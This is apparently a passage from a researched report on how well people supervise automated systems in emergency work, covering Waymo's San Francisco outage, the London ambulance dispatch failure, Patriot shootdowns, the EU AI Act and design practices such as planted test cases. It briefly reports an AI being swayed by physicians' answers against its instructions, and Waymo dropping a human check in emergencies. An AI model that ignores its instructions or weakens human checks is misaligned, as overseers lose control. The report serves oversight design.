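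Waymo would not tell city supervisors how many remote workers it had for each car, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. If there are too few, a queue can build up quickly. Suppose, for example, that 20 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then cars are stopped at junctions across the city.

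#### Effects on emergency crews

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments. It describes three fire department responses that Waymo cars obstructed:

- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.
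- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff rang the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another Waymo blocked a fire department vehicle on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who rang the company was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city had first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

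The agency does not report what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance. At 5:46, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

The obstruction at the substation happened well before the surge in requests, so the backlog may not explain every case. But the backlog did add to the load on city dispatchers, who made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services on a day when 911 calls were about 40 percent above average. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the dispatchers probably spent most of that time on hold.

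Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who had earlier simulated how many drones one person can supervise, argued that the episode showed a need to regulate remote operations. Some of the cars were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately.

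#### Removing the question

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to notify its cars that a region has lost power. The company's product director said at a city hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact a person at a dark traffic light, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo dropped this requirement because it had too few people to answer the requests. That may be the right decision if staff nearly always said yes, but it also removes a human check during the kind of emergency in which conditions are least familiar.

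ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026 and that the mayor called for statewide standards. The state regulator asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026) and approved a large expansion of the company's service that August. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm in November (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*), an option that an emergency line does not have.

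### What the supervisors were missing

The supervisors in these cases lacked different things, so no single remedy would have helped them all.

| Case | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Wrong vehicle locations; warnings lost off the screen | Ran short as errors multiplied | Incomplete, inconsistent training | Could use only the computer's proposals |
| Tempe | Clear view of the pedestrian | Probably enough for an attentive driver | Trained and familiar with the route | Could brake or steer at any moment |
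| Patriot | False radar track; unclear effect of an order | Very short | Trained in drills, less in judgement | Could stop an engagement |
| San Francisco | No early warning of the surge | Too few answers per minute | No evidence of a shortage | Could advise a car but not drive it |

The Tempe operator had the information, time, skill and authority she needed, but she was not paying attention. A check of her training and authority would have found nothing wrong. In London, closer attention would have helped little as long as staff had to use only the computer's proposals.

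Lack of skill was probably a factor in London and in the Patriot shootdowns, but only in London is there direct evidence that people had lost a skill. The ambulance service had done much of its training well before the original launch date, and the inquiry found "significant 'skills decay'" by the time staff needed the training. They had forgotten how to use the new system, but on 4 November they could still dispatch ambulances by hand because they had done so until recently.

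Patriot missile systems in automatic mode caused harm by firing when nobody intervened, and Waymo's cars caused harm by waiting for someone to answer. Waiting is usually safer for a single car at a junction, but not when hundreds of cars wait at once and an ambulance has to get through. A service that requires human approval for every dispatch therefore needs to know how many approvals its staff can give in an hour, and what the software will do when they fall behind.

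### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The Tempe prosecution looks like an example of a human supervisor taking the blame for failures that were partly the company's. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Only the operator was convicted, although Uber had disabled the emergency braking, removed the second operator and neglected to check the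 videos.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes who was punished more accurately than it describes how much control the operator had. Holding her partly responsible was reasonable, because she could have braked and company policy prohibited using a phone while driving. However, she had no control over the decisions that made her the only safeguard, and it was predictable that some of Uber's 254 operators would eventually stop watching. Uber did not escape all consequences, since it settled with the victim's family.

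In the Patriot case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Navy also blamed the crew at first when the destroyer USS John McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* recounts that later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

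The operator does not always end up with the blame. London's managers constantly attributed the dispatch system's problems to deliberate misuse by ambulance crews. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this, concluded that any misuse was only one of many causes, and held management mostly responsible. After the San Francisco power cut, a Waymo manager accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps. An independent inquiry can shift blame, but its legal effect may be limited. US law, for example, bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages.

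### What accident reports leave out

Because investigators start from failures, good and poor supervision can look alike to them. Suppose the software in one city makes ten dangerous errors a year and its supervisors catch nine, or 90 percent. In another city, the software makes two and the supervisors catch one, or half. Each city has one accident, and an investigator would find much the same thing in both, that a person missed an error.

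The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what the errors are compared with. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven engagements, which is a very high error rate. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which makes the same two errors look extremely rare. Neither comparison measures how often a crew stopped the system from firing at a friendly aircraft.

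Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important warning seem more obvious than it was. Hawley accuses the Army board of this hindsight bias. Near misses rarely get a full investigation. For example, the public account of the Bourbon Street misclassification in New Orleans comes from the director of the agency that runs the software.

Accident reports are much better at showing that a particular kind of failure is possible than at showing how often a human check works. After the F-18 was shot down, nobody could reasonably assume that a standby switch was a safe substitute for changing the operating mode. But to decide whether a human check is worth keeping, an organisation also needs records from days without accidents. In Waymo's case, it would be useful to know how often remote workers told a car not to cross a dark junction, and how often they were right.

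## Meaningful human control and the legal duty of oversight

The Patriot crews of 2003 had authority over every missile, yet their battery shot down a friendly aircraft that nobody had chosen to attack. Campaigners worried that future weapons would leave people even less control, so they looked for a stricter standard than human presence. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The principle was that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and remain morally responsible for them.

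The vagueness of the term "meaningful human control" may have helped it spread, because governments could support it without agreeing on what control requires. Liu and Xu find that it still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to define the term is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). They point out that a person can be in the loop but control very little, for example if their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a real difference may lack control if they misunderstand what the system can do.

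Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. They treat an autonomous system as part of the way people decide and act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even when circumstances change. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Triage software could similarly learn that serious calls tend to be short, and then underrate a stroke because the patient's husband talks at length.

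The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. This person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing mainly to prevent harm, not to find somebody to blame. Someone who knows a system's limits and expects to answer for it has the knowledge and motive to act before anyone gets hurt.

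Suppose a county lets software decide which ambulance to send to each call. The software sends the nearest suitable crew to the sickest patient, keeps one ambulance free on each side of the river, and changes its choice if a road floods or a patient gets worse. The county's doctors set these priorities, and tests on a wide range of ordinary calls show that the software follows them. For such calls, the software meets the tracking condition, even though no dispatcher approves its choices.

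The same system fails the tracing condition because no one both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The vendor's engineers know that the software treats each call as a separate event and cannot manage a train crash with fifty casualties. They assume that the county will switch it off in a major incident, and consider that the county's responsibility. The head of dispatch accepts responsibility for every ambulance but believes that the software can handle major incidents, so nobody switches it off when a train derails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

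Teaching the head of dispatch about the limit would close this gap without changing the software. Requiring a dispatcher to approve every ambulance would not close it if the dispatcher shared the head's mistaken belief.

Under the two conditions, somebody still has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the software must respond to them. A system can also meet both conditions while serving a bad policy, such as a deliberate decision to neglect remote villages. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review, found that tracing and tracking appeared often in the literature, but that researchers did not agree on which conditions were essential.

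### Which emergency software the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch police, fire or ambulance crews or set their priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients. The Act permits these systems if they meet this and other requirements.

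The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The table gives some of the Commission's examples. The number 112 is the EU's common emergency number.

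| What the software does | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns urgency to 112 calls and routes responders | High-risk | It classifies calls and sets priorities |
| Listens to a live call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |
| Transcribes an unclear call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
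| Simulates disasters to train responders | Not high-risk | It handles no live calls |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, using data from crews, drones and robots | Exempt | It presents facts without ranking patients |

The second example closely resembles the cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen, where dispatchers were free to ignore the software. Under the draft, that freedom does not affect the classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose. A vendor therefore cannot escape the high-risk rules simply by adding a human who makes the final decision.

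The exemption for transcription is harder to justify. A transcription error such as "Mill Lane" for "Hill Lane" can send an ambulance to the wrong street, even though the software has classified nothing. The draft partly addresses this by treating connected components as one system if their combined output influences the decision. A transcription tool that feeds a triage program would therefore lose its exemption, while the same tool sold separately might keep it.

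Human involvement can still affect whether software counts as high-risk in borderline cases. The draft exempts software that interprets wildfire or flood data to help a service position firefighters in advance, because it only prepares an assessment that analysts and a commander then evaluate and confirm. But software that clearly recommends how to allocate staff to a wildfire is high-risk, even if it only supports human decisions. Vendors will have an incentive to describe recommendations as preparation, so regulators will need to check how services use the output.

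The Act's list of high-risk systems also includes software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A program that scores call-takers' real calls could fall into this category even if it never influences a dispatch.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 mainly requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Gaube and colleagues say this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

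Article 26 of the Act sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer such as an ambulance service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

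These duties would have exposed some of the failures in earlier cases. London's dispatchers in 1992 lacked the authority to depart from the computer's proposals, and Article 26 would now require a service to give its overseers that authority. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions despite a warning.

The Act requires competent overseers but does not specify how a service should keep them competent. It sets no minimum amount of unaided practice, no interval for retesting and no share of planted errors that an overseer must catch. A lawyer could reasonably argue that "necessary competence" is a continuing duty, so a dispatcher competent in 2028 must still be competent in 2033. But without a test, neither the service nor a regulator could easily tell whether the dispatcher still was. A service could file training certificates from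 the first year and have no evidence of which errors its staff can still detect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) loosened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge. The Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". It now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. According to the amendment's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies. The amendment keeps Article 26's requirement that overseers be competent, but does not define competence.

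The Act as amended requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying both articles, and these could fill part of the gap by explaining what evidence of continuing competence a regulator should expect. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of certain groups, including local public authorities, many of which could not afford an elaborate testing programme.

### When the duties begin

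The high-risk duties were due to apply to emergency-call software from 2 August 2026, but the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected. Patient-triage software that counts as a medical device may instead fall under the rules for regulated products, which apply from 2 August 2028.

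If a system is already in use before the duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public call centre that installed triage software in November 2027 and did not change its design could therefore use it for another 32 months before the oversight duties applied. The amendment sets no such deadline for systems intended only for private ambulance companies.

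The delay does give services that have not yet installed such software time to measure their call-takers' unaided skill first.

### Federal and local rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. In April 2025 the White House budget office instructed federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight, and training and assessment for operators. Including assessment is a useful step towards checking what operators can do. But the instruction binds only federal agencies, while cities, counties and their contractors run most 911 centres.

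State and local rules tend to cover particular technologies. A Washington State law allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". The law would apply to a police drone programme that identified people from video, but not to software that ranks medical calls.

Several cities regulate surveillance technology. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before using a surveillance technology, a city department must publish a report on its proposed uses and effects, discuss it at an open meeting and obtain the city council's approval. Seattle's ordinance, which covers the fire department's proposed drones, is similar.

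Such ordinances give elected officials a chance to refuse a system, which the AI Act does not generally do. However, a system has to count as surveillance before anyone reviews it, and Seattle did not put its medical-call prompts through that review. The process also concentrates on privacy and civil liberties, so a council could approve a system with strong privacy rules without learning whether a dispatcher can recognise its mistakes.

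### Green's case against oversight rules

Green's objection applies to oversight rules in both Europe and America. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents about human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them into three approaches. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

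Green argues that a token human can satisfy the first approach. The second gives people real authority, but they often use it badly. He cites evidence that London police judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were, and that American judges tended to override risk scores to detain more people. The third approach usually depends on overseers who can understand the system, disagree with it and consider all the relevant information. Studies found that explanations could increase people's trust in wrong advice, and that seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight than other considerations.

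A good overseer of a very accurate system should rarely disagree with it, but some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that the human is not really deciding. A dispatcher could meet a target for overrides by rejecting good recommendations, which dispatchers in the Swedish trial often did even without a target.

Second, he argues that these rules do harm by making bad systems look safe. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than human judgement, then answer its critics by pointing to the human who checks it. If something goes wrong, the agency can also conveniently blame that person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

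Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show that the proposed oversight works, and obtain democratic approval before they begin. If officials would not trust a system without a human checking it, he thinks they should improve the system or stop using it. He does not conclude that governments should remove people and let algorithms run alone.

### How far the criticism holds

The AI Act avoids part of the problem because, under the Commission's draft, adding a token human does not exempt emergency-call software from the high-risk rules, and the Act also sets requirements for accuracy, data and risk management. Human oversight could still give false reassurance, because a service can appoint an overseer with the right title and training record without measuring how many errors that person catches.

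Green also cites evidence that oversight can work. In a study of a child-welfare system in Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In London, dispatchers kept a poor ambulance system usable for months while they could correct it. They had information that the computer lacked, such as a radio message from a crew that was not where the screen showed it. Oversight is more likely to work in such cases than when a judge and an algorithm use the same file.

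Before adopting a system, agencies can test whether people can supervise it. Green proposes starting with experiments on ordinary volunteers, which are quick and cheap, and then running them with the professionals who will use the system. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure how well overseers perform with them.

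For a dispatch service, the test would have to compare dispatchers alone, the software alone and the two together. If the two together did no better than the software alone, the service could not honestly present the dispatcher as a safeguard against the software's errors. A good result would apply only to the people and software tested, and only for a while, so Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how people use the algorithm after adoption. Testing would not answer his deeper objection that perfect oversight of an unjust system would only make the injustice more efficient.

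Another reason to keep people involved is that callers need someone to argue with. If software gives a call low priority, the caller may know something that could justify a higher one, such as that the patient has stopped making sense in the last minute. A call-taker can listen and change the decision. Software might also adjust the priority, but if it misinterprets what the caller says, repeating the same words may not help.

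Many of the laws in Green's survey give people a right to human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use the right. In an emergency, the review would also come too late. A caller needs to reach someone during the call who has the authority to change the response. This is a strong argument for quick access to a human, but it does not show that a human must approve decisions nobody disputes.

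### Decisions that may not need a human

Green suggests deciding how much to automate by asking how much human discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. If the decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests show the algorithm is reliable, he thinks the algorithm should make most or all of the decisions. Too much human involvement could then make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and an agency should add the algorithm only if research shows it helps the people deciding.

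Working out which of forty ambulances can reach an address soonest needs little discretion, and a dispatcher who second-guessed a well-tested program would probably only add delay. Deciding whether to send a district's last free ambulance to a minor injury needs more, because it means weighing that patient's need against the risk to the next caller. A service could automate the first decision and leave the second to a person, even though both are part of dispatch.

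The need to act quickly can also justify leaving the human out of a decision. Automatic emergency braking could well have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, and requiring human approval before the brakes engage would defeat its purpose.

Meaningful human control is compatible with this kind of automation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control a system through earlier decisions about its design and use, without approving each action. They add that designers can change the surroundings so that a system meets fewer situations it cannot handle, for example by giving driverless cars a separate lane. New Orleans similarly restricts its AI agent to calls made near a known crash.

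Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output. A service might therefore lawfully let software send ambulances while a supervisor watches for faults and can stop the software. The service would also have to comply with the EU's data-protection law, which restricts some fully automated decisions about individuals but allows exceptions. It would need to be candid that the supervisor is there to catch a general breakdown and will probably miss a single wrong dispatch.

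## Design practices that aim to keep supervision effective

A supervisor who can stop the software may still miss an individual wrong dispatch. Researchers and regulators have suggested many ways to make this less likely, but they have run few controlled tests of them, and almost none with dispatchers or drone crews.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's advice | Inattention, deference | Tested in experiments, with mixed results |
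| Planted test cases | Inattention | Routine at airports; some laboratory tests |
| Limits on watch length | Inattention | A rule at EU airports; one test found no benefit to accuracy |
| Minimum recent practice | Lost skill | A rule for reactor operators and pilots; no known trial of the minimum itself |
| Simulation | Lost skill | Tested in medical training |
| Planned shifts without the tool | Lost skill | Proposed |
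| Defaults that return cases to a person; stopping points | Too little time or authority | In use in places; no good controlled test |
| Limits on cases per supervisor | Too little time | Proposed, partly from simulations |
| No penalty for overriding | Too little authority | Indirect laboratory evidence |
| Unaided-detection tests and outage drills | Unnoticed decline | Proposed for AI supervision |

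### Making people think about the case

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the software's answer. For example, a call-taker might have to enter a priority before the software shows its code. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea online with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested and explained an answer, and was right three-quarters of the time. In some rounds participants had no AI, and in some they saw its suggestion immediately. In the rest they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

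When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 percent of the time and found the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time. With forcing, they followed it 48 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. People without AI found the right ingredient on the same questions 49 percent of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

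Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions (57 percent with it, 56 percent without). Those averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing, at roughly 67 percent instead of 72. Forcing therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. People who liked a system more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a vendor that chose features by user satisfaction might well remove the forcing.

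Later experiments have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, imagine a step failing, or do both. None of these groups accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who only clicked "Proceed". The prompts appeared after people had read the AI's work, so this experiment is weak evidence about the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's answer.

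Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether physicians did better seeing an AI's opinion before or after giving their own, with 70 physicians working on difficult diagnoses. Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone they scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. However, the AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so the physicians received little bad advice to resist.

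Among physicians who followed the instructions, deciding first also added 92 seconds to cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes. The physicians' answers also appeared to influence the AI, although it had been instructed to analyse each case independently. A call centre that wants two separate opinions should withhold the call-taker's code from the software until the software has produced its own.

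*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is probably worth trying for a few decisions where a wrong answer is dangerous, but there is too little evidence to require it on every call.

Making the software's answer easier to check may also help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking the answer took about as much effort as doing the task. According to *AI Watchdog*, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking was easier. A triage screen could replay the few seconds in which the caller described the patient's breathing, which is quicker to check than a paragraph of reasons. The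 replay would not reveal a symptom the software had missed.

### Planted cases and shorter watches

Supervisors of good software seldom see an error, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many countries require airports to counter this with threat image projection, which inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

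Airports have used the system mainly for training and monitoring. In the paper's laboratory experiments, scattered test cases also helped people find real targets that seldom appear. The paper also examines why they helped, but a laboratory search task is very different from work in a dispatch room.

If triage software makes one serious error in a thousand calls and a call-taker handles 50 calls a shift, the call-taker encounters an error about once every twenty shifts. Planting one error per shift would make errors about 21 times as common. Managers would also learn within a few months whether the staff as a whole were catching the planted errors.

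A service could insert recorded calls during quiet periods, or add recorded video to a drone operator's training session, instead of planting errors in live calls. Realism is a problem even at airports, where fake threats are planted in X-ray scans of bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that visible flaws in these images could make them less effective. Similarly, a call-taker who recognises a recording may take more care than usual.

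The evidence for limits on watch length is weaker than their wide use suggests. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, quotes the EU rule that screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes and then take a break of at least 10 minutes. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners worked for an hour in a simulation, with or without those breaks. Performance did not decline in either group, but the breaks reduced distress. CASRA (2023) later reported that 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if officers could stop early when their concentration faded.

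The airport result offers little reassurance about long drone watches, because a screener judges a new bag every few seconds, while a drone operator may watch an empty river for half an hour. The EU pattern is also expensive because staffing one screen takes one and a half people, although the person on a break from the screen can do other work.

### Keeping people in practice

Gan and Gan describe two professions with legal minimums for recent practice. A licensed US reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

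No known trial has compared different minimums. The link between recent practice and better manual flying doesn't show how much practice is enough. The rules also measure activity rather than ability. A reactor operator could spend much of the required 56 hours watching a plant that is running normally. The 747 pilots who lost track of their position without the flight computer were working airline pilots, so they presumably met the landing requirement.

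For a call centre, a better minimum would count calls that a person triaged without seeing the software's answer, including some serious ones. Gan and Gan suggest adding a periodic unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the amount of practice on what people need to detect, and this amount may differ greatly from what fits into a rota.

Simulation can supply cases that rarely come up in ordinary work. A call-taker could handle ten simulated calls about suspected strokes in an afternoon and learn immediately which cases were strokes. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which medical simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They caution that exercises may not reproduce the variety of routine work. For example, if simulated callers always mention the decisive symptom,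 call-takers would be poorly prepared for real callers who leave it out.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly work without the AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The closest thing to a test comes from the Japanese hospital that had AI in only half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection was preserved there, but there was no comparison hospital with AI in every room, so nobody knows whether unaided practice was the reason.

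Shifts without the tool also deprive callers of its help. The software could instead run on every call but hide its suggested code until the call-taker had entered their own. Call-takers would then get some practice on every call, and callers would still benefit from the second opinion a few seconds later. Researchers would need to test whether this preserves skill, because call-takers may guess carelessly if they expect the software to correct them.

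### Giving supervisors the time and power to act

A default determines what happens when nobody intervenes. New Orleans's 911 agent returns unclear calls to a human operator, and Merritt and colleagues want drone systems to have similarly conservative defaults. The safe choice depends on the task. A drone can often hover while it waits for instructions, but a caller with chest pain should keep a high priority until somebody answers. These defaults send more work to people when the software is performing poorly, so a service needs enough staff to handle the extra work.

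Stopping points require a person's approval before a consequential step. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human checkpoints for military AI when a decision crosses a set escalation threshold, with more human involvement at higher risk. The paper reports no test of the scheme. The nearest evidence for drones is the twelve-person simulation in which requiring approval for each action worked better than allowing a veto.

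An emergency service could require human approval before an AI system cancels a crew, closes a call or transfers someone to a nurse line. It should limit these requests, because people stop reading them when they arrive constantly. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers approve related actions together and leaving routine checks to software. For example, a program can confirm that a drone's destination is inside the city before a person judges whether the flight is necessary.

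Supervisors also need spare time. Suppose that checking a case takes 40 seconds on average, and that cases arrive at random. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

$$W = t \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

Here $t$ is the average length of a check and $u$ is the share of the supervisor's time spent on checks. The formula assumes one supervisor and checks that vary widely in length.

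| Cases per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 40 seconds |
| 72 | 80% | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 81 | 90% | 6 minutes |

An increase from 72 to 81 cases an hour adds an eighth to the work but more than doubles the wait. A limit on cases or aircraft per supervisor should therefore leave supervisors with a lot of apparently idle time, which managers may find hard to justify in a budget. No known field test has established how many cases a dispatcher, or how many aircraft a drone operator, can safely supervise.

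Formal authority is of little use if using it harms a person's record. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and separating the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from approval. Some laboratory evidence suggests that incentives matter. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying for accuracy made people more likely to override AI advice, although they still withheld judgement only 7 percent of the time.

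Those experiments support rewarding accuracy rather than overrides themselves. A service can't tell which overrides were right until it knows how each patient fared. Until then, it can at least stop marking call-takers down for disagreeing with the software.

### Why agreement rates are not enough

How often a supervisor agrees with the software does not by itself show how well they catch its errors. Suppose triage software assigns 10,000 codes, of which 200 are wrong. A call-taker who rejects exactly those 200 agrees with the software 98 percent of the time. So does one who rejects 200 codes at random, catching about 4 of the wrong ones and rejecting about 196 correct ones. Someone who approves everything would agree 100 percent of the time, but so would a perfect supervisor in a month when the software made no mistakes.

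A fall in overrides is also ambiguous, because the software may have improved or people may have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people review cases faster without approving fewer of them, and whether they spend longer on complicated ones. These measures can prompt a closer look, but an experienced call-taker may be fast because the answer is obvious.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Once the true diagnosis is known, a hospital can count how often the AI's result led a clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong answer to a right one. A call centre could do the same if its call-takers decided before seeing the AI's result and the centre later obtained the hospital records.

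Researchers can study overrides properly when they know the correct answers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from AI as a wrong one from a human. Professionals do not always defer to software, at least in a test where almost half of the women had cancer.

#### Testing detection with and without the software

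Gan and Gan propose three tests on similar sets of cases: people alone, the software alone, and people using the software. Independent experts would first establish the right answers. Where real errors are too rare, the testers would plant known ones. The score, called d-prime, counts false alarms as well as catches:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. People who catch 50 percent of errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases score 1.645. If the software helps them catch 91.1 percent at the same false-alarm rate, they score 2.993.

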